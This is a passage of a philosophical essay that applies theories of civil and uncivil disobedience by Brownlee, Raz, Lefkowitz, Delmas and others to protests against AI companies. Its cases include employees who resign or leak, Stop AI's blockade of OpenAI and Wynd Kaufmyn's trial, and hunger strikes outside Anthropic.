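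Brownlee accepts that a state may sometimes have to override the right to disobey. Punishing a civil disobedient is then "wrong but justifiable", and the judge owes the disobedient an apology. William Smith asks whether a judge would owe one even to a neo-Nazi who had protested in a suitably restrained way. Brownlee says yes, provided the judge makes clear that the apology is for not making room for his expression and does not condone his cause. Brownlee also allows the state to charge protesters a modest sum to cover the costs of their protest.

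### Raz and Lefkowitz

Raz accepts that rights can protect wrong acts, which is one reason he is careful about granting them. If people have a right to civil disobedience, one's political opponents have it too. He derives any such right from the right to take part in politics. When an illiberal state denies some people that right, they may exercise it as if the law recognised it. A liberal state by definition protects political participation adequately, so a right to civil disobedience would have nothing further to protect.

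One can reply that no actual state is as liberal as the one Raz describes. This reply is stronger for protesters with less political influence. A well-connected engineer in San Francisco can publish an essay and call her senator, while someone in Kenya who fears the same technology has no vote in the country that could stop it.

David Lefkowitz takes a position in between. In *On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience*, Lefkowitz (2007) defends a moral right to suitably restrained disobedience, so he thinks citizens may either obey the law or publicly disobey it. He starts from the fact that democratic debates have to stop at some point so that somebody can make a decision. The losers can accept this and still point out that they might have won with more time or money. Lefkowitz thinks they should be able to keep contesting the result, including by civil disobedience, to reduce the influence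 of luck. He holds that the state may penalise them for this, which means imposing a burden that carries no moral condemnation, but may not punish them.

Brownlee doubts that anyone could distinguish a heavy penalty from a punishment. She also thinks Lefkowitz's argument protects too few people, because it gives the right only to those at a political disadvantage. Suppose most voters want strict controls on AI, but the companies' lobbyists are blocking those controls. The protesters then belong to the majority, and Lefkowitz would have to explain in what sense they have lost. Brownlee's basis for the right covers them without that explanation. But Lefkowitz can say why the right is political, and why people who use it should acknowledge that others have an equal say.

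Daniel Weinstock presses the democratic objection against Brownlee, arguing that breaking the laws of a well-functioning democracy merely because one disagrees with them is moral self-indulgence, however deep the conviction. He thinks disobedience does a legitimate service only when it raises an issue that legislators are not considering at all. Brownlee replies that civil disobedients are gadflies who don't claim to make the law, and that lobbyists and the fear of losing office can keep legislators from using what they know. Her reply is fair but limited. By Weinstock's test, American AI protesters lost much of their case when members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, since they can now only say that the issue deserves more attention than it gets.

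### An excuse for people who act on conviction

Brownlee also argues for a new defence in criminal law. A defendant who offers a justification claims that she had good enough reasons for what she did, while one who offers an excuse claims only that someone in her position could reasonably think she had such reasons, even if she was wrong. Horder proposed an excuse of this kind for certain private acts, such as refusing a blood transfusion. Brownlee calls it the demands-of-conviction defence and argues that civil disobedients have a better claim to it than private objectors, because they are willing to act openly.

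She gives two grounds for it. The first is autonomy, because a state that always expects people to put the law, however trivial, before their deepest commitments gives too much weight to obedience. The second is psychological. People who must constantly act against their convictions become alienated from themselves and lose the habit of judging and acting responsibly, which eventually makes them worse at keeping good laws too. She rejects the idea that conviction leaves protesters unable to help themselves, because it would insult serious protesters and help fanatics most.

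Lefkowitz thinks the defence Brownlee calls an excuse is really a justification, because if the protester had a right to act as she did, the law had no authority over her on that point. Brownlee replies, as in the stereo example, that having a right to do something is not a reason to do it. The dispute is partly about labels, but it affects what an acquittal would mean. If the defence is an excuse, a court can acquit a protester without endorsing her protest, which judges may find easier to accept. In the British Columbia case, the court admitted as evidence parts of the opening pages of Brownlee's report, on the history and concept of civil disobedience. Her argument for the new excuse comes much later in the report.

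### One employee, three choices

Consider an engineer at an AI company whose manager asks her to help build a system that will do AI research by itself. She thinks that people could lose control of such a system and that it is wrong to build one now.

She could refuse the assignment, which is probably lawful. If she tells her manager why, Brownlee's marks don't count against her, because she has taken a risk and opened an argument. They would count against her if she pleaded overwork. Consistency is the hardest mark for her to meet. If she then speeds up the same project from another desk, she has avoided the assignment but is still doing what she objects to. To meet the universality mark, she must also believe that the colleague who takes over is doing wrong, and Brownlee would expect her to raise it with him.

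Brownlee says the right to civil disobedience gives some protection against interference by anyone, so one might argue that an engineer should also have some protection against being fired for a lawful refusal. But a company that has to keep paying her when she won't do the job is paying for her moral conviction. Moving her to other work, as a hospital might do with a nurse who objects to abortion, seems a reasonable compromise when there is other work she can accept, which there won't be if she objects to everything the company does.

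She could instead resign and speak publicly. Brownlee's own model is More, who resigned his office before he was executed. Jacob Coxon did something similar, at far lower risk, in September 2026. After three years of research into training AI models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he resigned with a public post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads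 another Anthropic team, also backed parts of the warning.

Coxon stopped doing what he condemned, put his name to his reasons and started an argument, so he does well on all four marks. Resigning is still weaker evidence of sincerity than going to prison, since a researcher with valuable shares and other job offers may not lose much by it. Staying doesn't make Hubinger and Marks insincere. Consistency requires people to avoid what they believe is wrong, so the two would fail that test only if they believed that working at Anthropic was wrong. Someone can think AI might kill everyone and also think that doing safety research there makes this less likely.

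The marks apply in the same way to other causes. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left the company over its current military contracts, not over fears of an AI apocalypse. Alex Turner also left DeepMind over a Pentagon deal, after a long effort to stop it from inside. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying senior colleagues, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposing a framework that was never evaluated. Brownlee's dialogue condition requires this sort of effort.

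None of these people needed a right to break the law to resign, but speaking about their work can sometimes breach a legal obligation. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among DeepMind employees in London with legally binding limits on what they may say. An employee under such limits might breach them just by explaining why she left.

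The engineer's remaining choice is to leak, for instance by giving a reporter test results that the company has kept from the public. This may be a crime, depending on the documents and the country. Brownlee cares most about whether the engineer later owns up. Edward Snowden copied files on American mass surveillance in secret, but then named himself and defended what he had done, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Brownlee among those who call his leaks civil disobedience. Delmas classes leaks as uncivil, but for her that does not settle whether they are justified. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 and has not stood trial, so bearing the risks evidently does not require staying to be arrested.

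An engineer who stays anonymous permanently fails the non-evasion requirement and gives nobody the chance to question her. Brownlee would therefore give her less protection than someone who signs their name. This is hard on a leaker who faces a very long sentence, and critics of the requirement argue that it's unreasonable to expect people to accept such severe punishment. As with the luckier Thomas More, fear for her family doesn't show that she is insincere.

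Brownlee's parsimony condition also makes the leak harder to justify. It restricts outsiders less than influential people and insiders, who have easier ways to be effective. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development, so some staff can object in public without taking any documents. The engineer has a better case if the company is hiding something that nobody could learn from a letter, and if she releases only what shows the danger.

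### When the sincere protester is wrong

Suppose Yann LeCun is right that AI poses no threat to human survival, and the ten people in the company's lobby were mistaken. Brownlee would probably say that their protest was unjustified because it lacked a just cause, but that they had a right to make it and a court should excuse them. She could accept a modest bill for the disruption. Lefkowitz would allow a penalty that carried no moral condemnation. Raz would say that a fair court in a liberal state could punish them as ordinary trespassers without violating their rights.

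Brownlee's account fits moral mistakes better than factual ones, and these protesters are wrong about a fact. She distinguishes moral convictions from factual ones, such as the belief that the Earth is round, and says that factual convictions need not meet the universality or dialogue conditions. Taken literally, this would let someone protesting against AI refuse to discuss the odds of disaster and debate only the morality of risking everyone's lives, which hardly anyone disputes. Brownlee can't want that, since she thinks a dissenter must be open to correction. When a moral conviction rests on a forecast, the dialogue condition has to cover the forecast too.

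That change would also help with an objection from Christopher Cowley. Rosa Parks, he says, was not open to the possibility that she was wrong about segregation, and it would be strange to ask her to be. But new evidence could show that someone protesting against AI has exaggerated fears, so it is fair to ask what would change her mind, and to doubt her seriousness if nothing would.

Brownlee also expects a conviction to meet a minimum standard of logic and evidence. She mentions parents who refuse to take a child with treatable diabetes to a doctor because they believe only prayer should heal. The ten protesters easily meet this standard even if LeCun is right. They can cite Hubinger's estimate, or a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. A judge can decide whether this evidence makes their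 fear reasonable without deciding who is right about AI. Someone who blocks a clinic because she thinks vaccines contain tracking devices would not meet the standard. It will be harder to apply to beliefs that a few qualified people hold and most reject.

The right also covers their opponents, such as people who hold a sit-in against a ban because they expect AI to cure cancer. That symmetry was awkward under Rawls's conditions, but Brownlee can accept it as long as both groups keep to acts that do limited harm, because a group that turns out to be wrong will then have wasted only an afternoon and some police time.

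For the same reason, the right does not get stronger as the feared disaster gets bigger. Brownlee's right protects a protester who thinks everyone will die within three years no more than one who objects to a new car park, because it rests on her being a person with convictions, whatever they are. If she concludes that restrained protest is too slow and that she has to damage something, she can no longer rely on a right that protects people even when they are wrong. She has to show that her action is justified, which depends heavily on whether the danger is real.

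## Blocking doors and occupying offices

Ten people who sit in front of the only door to an AI company obstruct its engineers, who can't get in whether or not they listen to the protest. If the same people sat in the lobby instead, the engineers could go on working. Rawls excludes obstruction from civil disobedience, and it is hard to defend under Brownlee's right to disobey, which she reserves for restrained acts that communicate something.

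One way to tell persuasion from coercion is to ask what a protest would achieve if it changed nobody's mind. If the answer is nothing, the protesters are relying on persuasion, but if they would still get part of what they want, such as a week in which the company trains no new model, they are relying at least partly on coercion. Many blockades involve both, because a locked door keeps staff out and attracts reporters.

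### The argument for persuasion

Brownlee thinks civil disobedients have good reason to prefer persuasion to coercion, because they want lasting change. People who give in to pressure tend to go back to their old ways once it stops, unless they have come to accept the reasons for changing. She also bases the right to disobey on respect for people as reasoning beings. Coercion fits badly with that respect, since a protester who can force her opponents to comply no longer needs to reason with them. These arguments don't rule out all pressure, and a protest that inconvenienced nobody would be easy to ignore.

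Lefkowitz argues from democracy instead. His argument gives people who have lost a vote a claim to another hearing, but not to the result they voted for, so it doesn't justify forcing the majority to give way.

Brownlee's point about lasting change is a strong objection to blockading a single AI company, because the staff will return when the blockade ends and the company's competitors will have lost no time. The objection is weaker against someone who expects a disaster next year, because that person may value a delay of a few months if others can use the time to make AI safer or pass a law.

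### King, Smith and Aitchison on direct action

Martin Luther King thought that pressure and persuasion were compatible. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), he wrote that non-violent direct action creates a crisis that forces a community which has refused to negotiate to face the issue. That spring, black residents of Birmingham, Alabama, boycotted the downtown shops and held sit-ins at their lunch counters. White business leaders then helped negotiate an agreement to desegregate the counters. Some of them may have come to see segregation as wrong, but they also wanted their customers back.

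By 1967 King wanted more than negotiation, and he called for mass civil disobedience in the northern cities as an alternative to riots. He said that a statement to society was not enough and that there had to be "a force that interrupts its functioning at some key point". He favored pressure because he thought people who profit from an injustice seldom give it up because they have lost an argument. This seems at least as true of companies that have invested billions of dollars in AI as it was of Birmingham's shopkeepers. But King was also defending people whom southern officials had kept from voting, while Americans who oppose AI can vote.

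In *Disruptive Democracy* (2018), the political theorist William Smith treats direct action as a distinct kind of protest, meant to hamper a practice and not just to argue against it. As a deliberative democrat, he thinks a decision gets much of its authority from the quality of the public debate behind it. In his work on civil disobedience, he worries about "deliberative inertia", in which established views dominate debate so thoroughly that challengers can't get a hearing. Disruption can help break that inertia. This reasoning gives more support to a blockade that starts a debate than to one that continues after everybody has heard the protesters' case and rejected it.

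Guy Aitchison goes further in *Domination and Disobedience* (2018). He draws on republican political theory, which holds that people are unfree when somebody else has unchecked power over them, even if that person treats them well. People who may only appeal to the conscience of those who dominate them still depend on those people's goodwill, so Aitchison thinks they may also use coercive disobedience to resist. His argument fits the AI protesters' complaint that a handful of companies decide how much danger everyone else must live with. But it also applies to the protesters, because a small group that could shut down AI research would have a great deal of unchecked power over people hoping for new medicines.

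### A veto that nobody gave them

A sharper form of the objection that lawbreaking is undemocratic is that people who block a door to stop something the law allows give themselves a veto. A constitution normally gives that power to somebody, such as a president, who answers to the voters for using it. The blockade also gives them more say than their neighbours, who may want the company to go ahead but have only one vote each.

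The blockades by anti-abortion groups such as Operation Rescue illustrate the objection. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, their members sat in front of clinics in large numbers to stop anyone from entering. Supreme Court rulings prevented legislatures from passing the ban they wanted. In 1994 Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, which made such blockades a federal crime. Anyone who supports that law but would let protesters close an AI laboratory needs to explain the difference. They might say that a woman entering a clinic is deciding about her own body, whereas an AI company is deciding for everybody. The anti-abortion protester will answer that the woman is deciding for the foetus too. Arguments about blockades can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about who is in danger.

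AI protesters can also reply that the decision was never democratic in the way the objection assumes. Companies can pay lobbyists, donate to campaigns and get meetings with officials who would not meet the protesters. If that is why Congress hasn't acted, the blockaders are opposing the influence of a few rich firms, and their neighbours' equal votes have little to do with the inaction.

This reply is a good reason to defer less to the existing law, but it doesn't show that the blockaders' own policy deserves to prevail, since nobody knows what Congress would have decided without the lobbying. The natural remedy for an unfair debate is a fairer debate, and a blockade that lasts an afternoon may help by getting ignored people a hearing. If the blockaders stay until the company gives up, they have replaced one unequal influence with another, unless they can also show that most voters are on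 their side.

How long a blockade lasts and what would end it therefore matter a lot. A brief, symbolic blockade ends when the police clear it or the protesters go home, and it costs the company very little. It can affect AI policy only by changing the minds of people who hear about it, so Lefkowitz and Smith can accept it with little change to their position. An open-ended blockade ends when the target gives in. It works better the fewer choices it leaves the target, and its defenders have to show that the work is too dangerous to continue. A series of short blockades is harder to judge, because each is harmless by itself but together they would close the building for months.

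Most of the people who are most frightened of AI don't favour the most forceful obstruction, even though a symbolic blockade is nearly pointless when the deadline is very short. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their willingness to take drastic measures. Someone can think that AI may well kill everyone and also think that blocking a door won't make this any less likely, so the gap isn't necessarily a sign that the advocates don't believe their own warnings, though critics could take it that way.

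### Why PauseAI and Stop AI parted

The two best-known American protest groups disagree about blocking doors and occupying offices. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to campaign for a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, runs a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter both took part in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI says they started the new group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them carry out "illegal direct actions". Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she "kicked them out".

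Elmore gives a reason of principle when she describes her lobbying in Washington as "democratic change through democratic means". PauseAI wants legislators to bind the companies by law, which is easier to ask for if it obeys the law itself. She also has a practical reason. PauseAI US vets its volunteers and controls its messages closely so that the public won't associate it with extreme views, and an arrest could do a lot of harm to a group that needs meetings with members of Congress.

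The obvious objection to a rule against all lawbreaking is that it would have forbidden the lunch-counter sit-ins, which hardly anyone now regrets. PauseAI can answer that the students faced a system that shut them out, whereas its own members have secured meetings, and a bill to ban superintelligence is already before Congress. This answer is convincing as long as lobbying seems to be making progress. If the bill fails and the companies speed up, Stop AI will be able to argue that legal protest has been tried and has failed, though PauseAI will still have its practical reason for the rule.

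Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on developing AI of this kind, and it considers blockades a legitimate way to demand one. Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, told Goldman that non-violent organising matters partly because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Rawls made a similar argument about victims of injustice. Sizemore's argument is reasonable for frightened people who see no other outlet, but it is hard to test. If the authorities are right that Kirchner made threats against OpenAI in November 2025, the outlet did not work for everyone.

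### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco shut and sat down in front of them. One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years and had long been active in protests, including some against nuclear weapons. The company called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, the officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue on the public pavement a few feet away. Kaufmyn and the others refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

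In June 2026 a jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the first because of First Amendment free-speech problems. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail and would serve seven, because each day inside counts as two. The judge also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her sentence on 14 August.

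Mishaan had planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. It is unclear from published accounts whether the judge formally allowed this defence, but ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jury was not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. The jury heard testimony from Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley who has long warned about the technology, and Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her because of it.

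Kaufmyn seems to be the first person whom a court has sentenced to jail for protesting against AI, but she was not the first to be held in jail for it. Many reports describe her as the first to go to jail, and Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* says that she "is believed to be" the first. But Goldman reports that San Francisco County Jail had booked Reichstadter in early December 2025, eight months before Kaufmyn reported there. According to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, the jail was holding Reichstadter without bond before trial because he had allegedly broken a judge's order to keep away from OpenAI's premises. Kaufmyn went to jail to serve a sentence after a conviction.

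The blockade was in effect persuasion rather than coercion. It took place on Saturday 22 February, and KQED notes that the offices were closed, so it would have achieved almost nothing if nobody had heard about it. The protesters nevertheless talked as if they meant to stop the work. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they would put their bodies on the line to "try to prevent them from building that AGI system", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system generally smarter than humans. Before the trial, Kaufmyn and her two co-defendants readily agreed that they had prevented business operations.

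The democratic objection depends more on a blockade's effect than on its message. A few people in front of a closed office on a Saturday have not vetoed anything. But Stop AI planned more than a single symbolic act. When it announced its first blockade, in October 2024, it said that its members would keep returning to the gate after each release until a judge held them in custody. If thousands of people had joined them, the same plan would have closed the building. The group escapes the objection mainly because it is small, and it can't count on that defence if it builds the mass movement it wants.

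The police offer is the most awkward fact for Kaufmyn's side, because she could have delivered the same message to the same people from a few feet away. About two dozen people protested that way in October 2026, when they rallied outside an OpenAI office to ask Congress for a pause. Their rally was part of a walkout that KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports took place in 50 American cities. Kaufmyn chose an unlawful protest over a lawful one by refusing to move, and nobody needed the door she blocked that day.

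Her best reply is that she wanted the arrest and the trial. The defendants said they were going to court to draw attention to their cause, and a member of their defence team had served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre. (A court later quashed it.) Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came when Stop AI invited the press to City Hall at the start of the trial, according to its article *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, but Kaufmyn's imprisonment was reported as far away as Israel. She had also told reporters that she was willing to accept the consequences, as the usual definition of civil disobedience requires. Her reply explains why she broke the law, but it gives her no reason to chain a door rather than openly commit some other offence that would have kept nobody out.

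Markus Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University, defends her on broader grounds. In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo 2026), he asks whether citizens have a responsibility to disrupt, not just a right. He draws on the political theorist Clarissa Hayward, who argues that disruption forces people to confront things they would rather not know. This fits AI quite well, because people who earn a good salary from a technology, or just find it useful, have a motive not to think about where it may lead. But Hayward's argument is about getting people to pay attention, so it doesn't justify keeping the door shut once they have paid attention and still disagree.

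The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict sent "a resounding message" that protesters may not endanger public safety as a means to an end. Lefkowitz would object to the moral condemnation, but he could accept the community service as a penalty. The order to stay 20 yards away resembles the officers' original offer, because it lets Kaufmyn say whatever she likes about OpenAI as long as she isn't at the door. Mishaan still planned to challenge it.

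Even before the order, Kaufmyn and her fellow organisers were turning their attention from company executives to San Francisco's elected supervisors. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," she told Gazetteer SF. Supervisors can be persuaded, though a city can't impose an international ban.

### Two hours in Washington

On 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn reported to jail, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of a Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs such as "OpenAI bought my Senator". They stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organised the occupation as one of many protests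 that month asking politicians to "Dump Big Tech".

This protest is easier to defend than a blockade of a laboratory. The students were complaining that money buys political influence, and they chose a place where a company tries to influence politicians. Onlookers could see the connection, much as they could at a segregated lunch counter. The democratic objection is also weakest here, because the students were challenging how decisions get made, not trying to stop something that voters had approved. Their case did not depend on a particular estimate of the danger either. Raya Gupta, one of the organisers, talked about jobs, drinking water and elections, and someone who finds the idea of an AI takeover ridiculous can still worry about those.

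Still, a slogan on a sign is not evidence that OpenAI has bought a senator. Lobbying is legal, unions and environmental groups do it too, and the students' own campaign was an attempt to put pressure on politicians. To support their complaint, the students would have to show that the company's money gets it something that other people can't get by argument. Their protest in the lobby was mild enough that they hardly needed to show this first. If they had tried to keep the lobbyists out permanently, they would have been silencing one side of a debate they wanted to make fairer.

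Police also arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). The crowd included AI researchers, according to *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026). A protest in San Francisco could hardly have stopped a sale of shares on Wall Street, so this one too could have achieved almost nothing except by changing people's minds.

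### Do hunger strikes persuade or coerce?

A hunger striker on a public pavement blocks nobody and usually breaks no law. In September 2025 Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to meet him, acknowledge that AI might threaten humanity's existence and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

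Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike at the same place in late November 2026, and 2 December was his tenth day. His main demand is that Anthropic stop working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he also wants the company to stop training AI altogether and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. But Callender listed eight conditions and said he would end the strike if any one were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). He has also asked for a warning that AI might kill everyone.

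There is a good case for calling this persuasion, because the striker suffers nearly all the harm himself and takes no options away from the company. Executives who think his fears are absurd can still walk past him into the office each morning, which they could not do if he had chained the door. By suffering in public, he gives evidence that he means what he says and passes Brownlee's test of non-evasion.

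But a hunger strike can also work on people who reject all of the striker's arguments, because they may give in simply to keep him alive. The classic example is Gandhi's fast of September 1932. From prison, he vowed to fast to the death against a British government plan to give India's "untouchables", now called Dalits, separate electorates in which they would choose their own representatives. The Dalit leader B. R. Ambedkar thought his people needed separate electorates, but within days he accepted reserved seats in a common electorate instead. He later condemned the fast bitterly. Although Gandhi had not blocked or broken anything, Ambedkar had very little choice, because many Hindus would have blamed the Dalits if Gandhi had died.

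Whether a hunger strike coerces its target depends largely on whether the target can tolerate letting it continue. Amodei evidently could in 2025, and Reichstadter was much less famous than Gandhi. The size of the demand matters too. A company that handed over 80% of its revenue to save one man's life would soon face other strikers, perhaps including a cancer patient's son starving himself to make the company move faster. It therefore has good reason to refuse any demand that large, however sincere the striker is.

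Callender's smaller requests are different, because Anthropic can consider them on their merits. If its leaders think AI might kill everyone, they ought to say so clearly even without a hunger strike, and if they don't think so, his hunger is no reason to say it. He can properly ask them only to reconsider the question. They can do this more easily early in a strike than when he is close to death, because by then they will mostly be thinking about how to save him.

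## Delmas on disobedience that is not civil

Rawls, Brownlee and Lefkowitz ask when people may break the law, whereas Candice Delmas, a philosopher at Northeastern University in Boston, asks when they must. In *A Duty to Resist*, Delmas (2018) argues that citizens have duties to resist injustice, and that some of these duties call for uncivil disobedience. She defends some covert, offensive or forceful acts while accepting that they are uncivil.

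Delmas's book opens with the Freedom Riders, seven black and six white activists who left Washington in May 1961 to ride integrated buses through the segregated South. Mobs beat them and set fire to one of the buses. When a journalist asked a white rider why he felt responsible for taking part, he said he thought it was every American's responsibility. Delmas thinks he was right, whereas most theorists would call his conduct permissible or heroic but not required.

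### How reasons to obey become reasons to resist

The usual arguments for a duty to obey the law appeal to justice, fairness, the duty to rescue people in danger, or membership in a political community. Delmas argues that anyone who accepts one of these grounds is also committed to a duty to resist, because obeying the law is only one way of serving justice or fairness, and it may be a bad way when the law is unjust. She doesn't say which of the grounds succeeds, or whether a country like the United States is legitimate.

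Most versions of the natural duty of justice also require people to help improve their institutions. Institutions that are just on the whole can still hide things from the people who are supposed to control them. Americans, for example, could not object to the National Security Agency's mass surveillance until Edward Snowden leaked the evidence, which he could hardly have gathered openly. According to a review of *A Duty to Resist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Delmas counts this among the cases where the duty of justice may require uncivil methods.

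Delmas (2014), in *Political Resistance*, asks what fairness requires of people who benefit from an unjust scheme. Segregation gave white southerners better schools and jobs at black people's expense, whether or not they approved. A white southerner could have compensated a black neighbour, but the laws would have given him the same advantage the next day. Emigrating would have been a great hardship and left the laws unchanged. Delmas concludes that people who profit from an unfair scheme ought to help reform it radically, and to resist if reform requires resistance. In the book she uses this argument to justify what the white Freedom Rider did. He acted civilly, though, so fairness supports uncivil acts only where civil ones would not bring about the reform.

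The philosopher Christopher Wellman bases the duty to obey the law on a duty to rescue others from danger. Everyone would be in danger without a state, he argues, so each citizen owes it to the others to help keep the state going, as long as the burden isn't too great. Delmas replies that the same "Samaritan" duty can require people to break a law that forbids a rescue. Cédric Herrou, a French farmer accused of helping undocumented migrants cross the border from Italy, said he thought it was his duty. In the nineteenth century, Americans hid runaway slaves from their pursuers. Such rescuers usually have to act in secret, because acting openly would lead the authorities to the people they are protecting. Delmas also extends the duty from single emergencies to dangers that unjust laws keep producing, and thinks people must help remove the cause of those dangers.

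Her last ground is political membership. Following Ronald Dworkin, she holds that members of a political community owe one another respect as equals, and that they may have to resist laws and practices that violate that respect. One of her examples is Bobby Sands, an Irish Republican Army (IRA) prisoner who died on hunger strike in Northern Ireland in 1981. Delmas counts hunger strikes as uncivil because the strikers harm themselves.

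### How much the duty demands

These conclusions are less demanding than they sound, because people may choose when and how to fulfil the duty to resist. Boycotting a company or joining a lawful march counts. Other obligations can outweigh the duty, and it does not require heroism, although Delmas thinks it forbids doing nothing at all. A particular uncivil act therefore seems to become obligatory only when nothing milder would work, and only for someone who is well placed to do it and can bear the consequences.

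Delmas also limits what resisters may do. Greenwood-Reeves (2019), in *Candice Delmas*, another review of the book, reports that resisters must respect other people's interests, including their lives and physical safety, as well as everyone's equal standing and the system of fundamental rights. The harm they do must be proportionate to the injustice and no greater than necessary. He thinks these limits might exclude violence against people in most circumstances but allow some damage to property. Delmas does accept some defensive force, such as the protection the Black Panthers offered black Americans. But her limits may be looser than they look. Sevel (2022), in *A Duty to Resist*, another review, cites an endnote that he takes to allow that the duty to resist may even require terrorism, which would be very hard to reconcile with respect for people's lives.

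People will sometimes misjudge what the duty requires. Delmas answers that acting on a sincere and informed judgement, even a fallible one, is better than obeying the law regardless of its content. She adds that people have duties to inform themselves and to deliberate with others before they act.

### Why she keeps "civil" narrow

Other theorists would call many of these acts civil. Brownlee's looser definition covers some of them. Robin Celikates, a radical democrat, thinks civil disobedients need only recognise some civic bond with their opponents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his definition can include massive disruption, destruction of property and restrained force in self-defence, and excludes only paramilitary confrontation. William Scheuerman, like Brownlee, counts Snowden's leaks as civil.

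There is a good case for defining civil disobedience more broadly. People associate the term with Gandhi and King, so calling an act civil makes it much easier to defend. King's movement was also more coercive than many of its admirers remember, and a narrow definition may hold today's protesters to a standard that he didn't meet.

Delmas agrees about the history, but she notes that most people still use the term in the narrow sense and expect civil protesters to be respectful. A philosopher who tells them that smashing windows is civil will probably fail to convince them, and the discussion will turn into a dispute about a word. Delmas would rather grant that the act is uncivil and ask whether it was justified. Besides, some principled lawbreakers have no message to communicate, such as a woman who hides a migrant in her house and hopes that nobody will find out.

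In *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience* (2023), Ten-Herng Lai and Chong-Ming Lim give a further reason for defining civil disobedience narrowly. Many philosophers, including Brownlee, think civil disobedience deserves some protection even when the protesters are wrong. Lai and Lim argue that this protection is acceptable because civil disobedience, narrowly defined, limits the costs that protesters can impose on others. If large-scale destruction of property counted as civil, people who mistakenly believed that solar panels were an environmental hazard would have a right to destroy solar farms. This is the best reason for a narrow definition when the facts are in dispute, because some of the people who act on their convictions will certainly be wrong.

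Scheuerman objects that "uncivil disobedience" groups whistleblowing, sabotage and vigilantism together merely because none of them is civil in the narrow sense. Delmas largely concedes this. She has since written that there can be no blanket defence of uncivil disobedience and no general right to it, so each kind needs its own justification. This seems right, but it means that we can learn very little from a successful defence of Snowden about whether riots are justified. People in different countries also draw the line between civil and uncivil disobedience differently. In 1999 French farmers led by José Bové dismantled a half-built McDonald's restaurant in a trade dispute. Many people in France regard this as a classic act of civil disobedience, but few Americans would.

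### Does a duty to resist really follow?

Sevel mainly objects that Delmas never makes clear how the duty to resist is connected to the duty to obey. Sometimes she seems to say that the traditional arguments for obedience imply a duty to resist, and sometimes only that they are compatible with one. The first claim is much stronger and would be remarkable if she could prove it.

The stronger claim is fairly plausible for justice and rescue, since a duty to improve institutions or to save people from danger is more than a duty to obey. But these duties only give people a goal. To support a covert or forceful act, Delmas also needs to show that the injustice is real, that lawful methods won't work, that this act will help, and that the good it does outweighs the harm. Someone who hid a runaway slave could be confident of all four. In most present-day cases people disagree about at least one,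 and Delmas's four grounds for the duties can't settle that disagreement.

Delmas's confidence about particular cases draws partly on the economist Amartya Sen's view that it is easier to recognise injustice than to say what justice is. Sevel thinks this is poor moral epistemology, and complains that Delmas judges dozens of contested cases without examining them. Sen's view is plausible about slavery, but it doesn't help with AI, because well-informed people disagree about whether the same companies are doing anything wrong.

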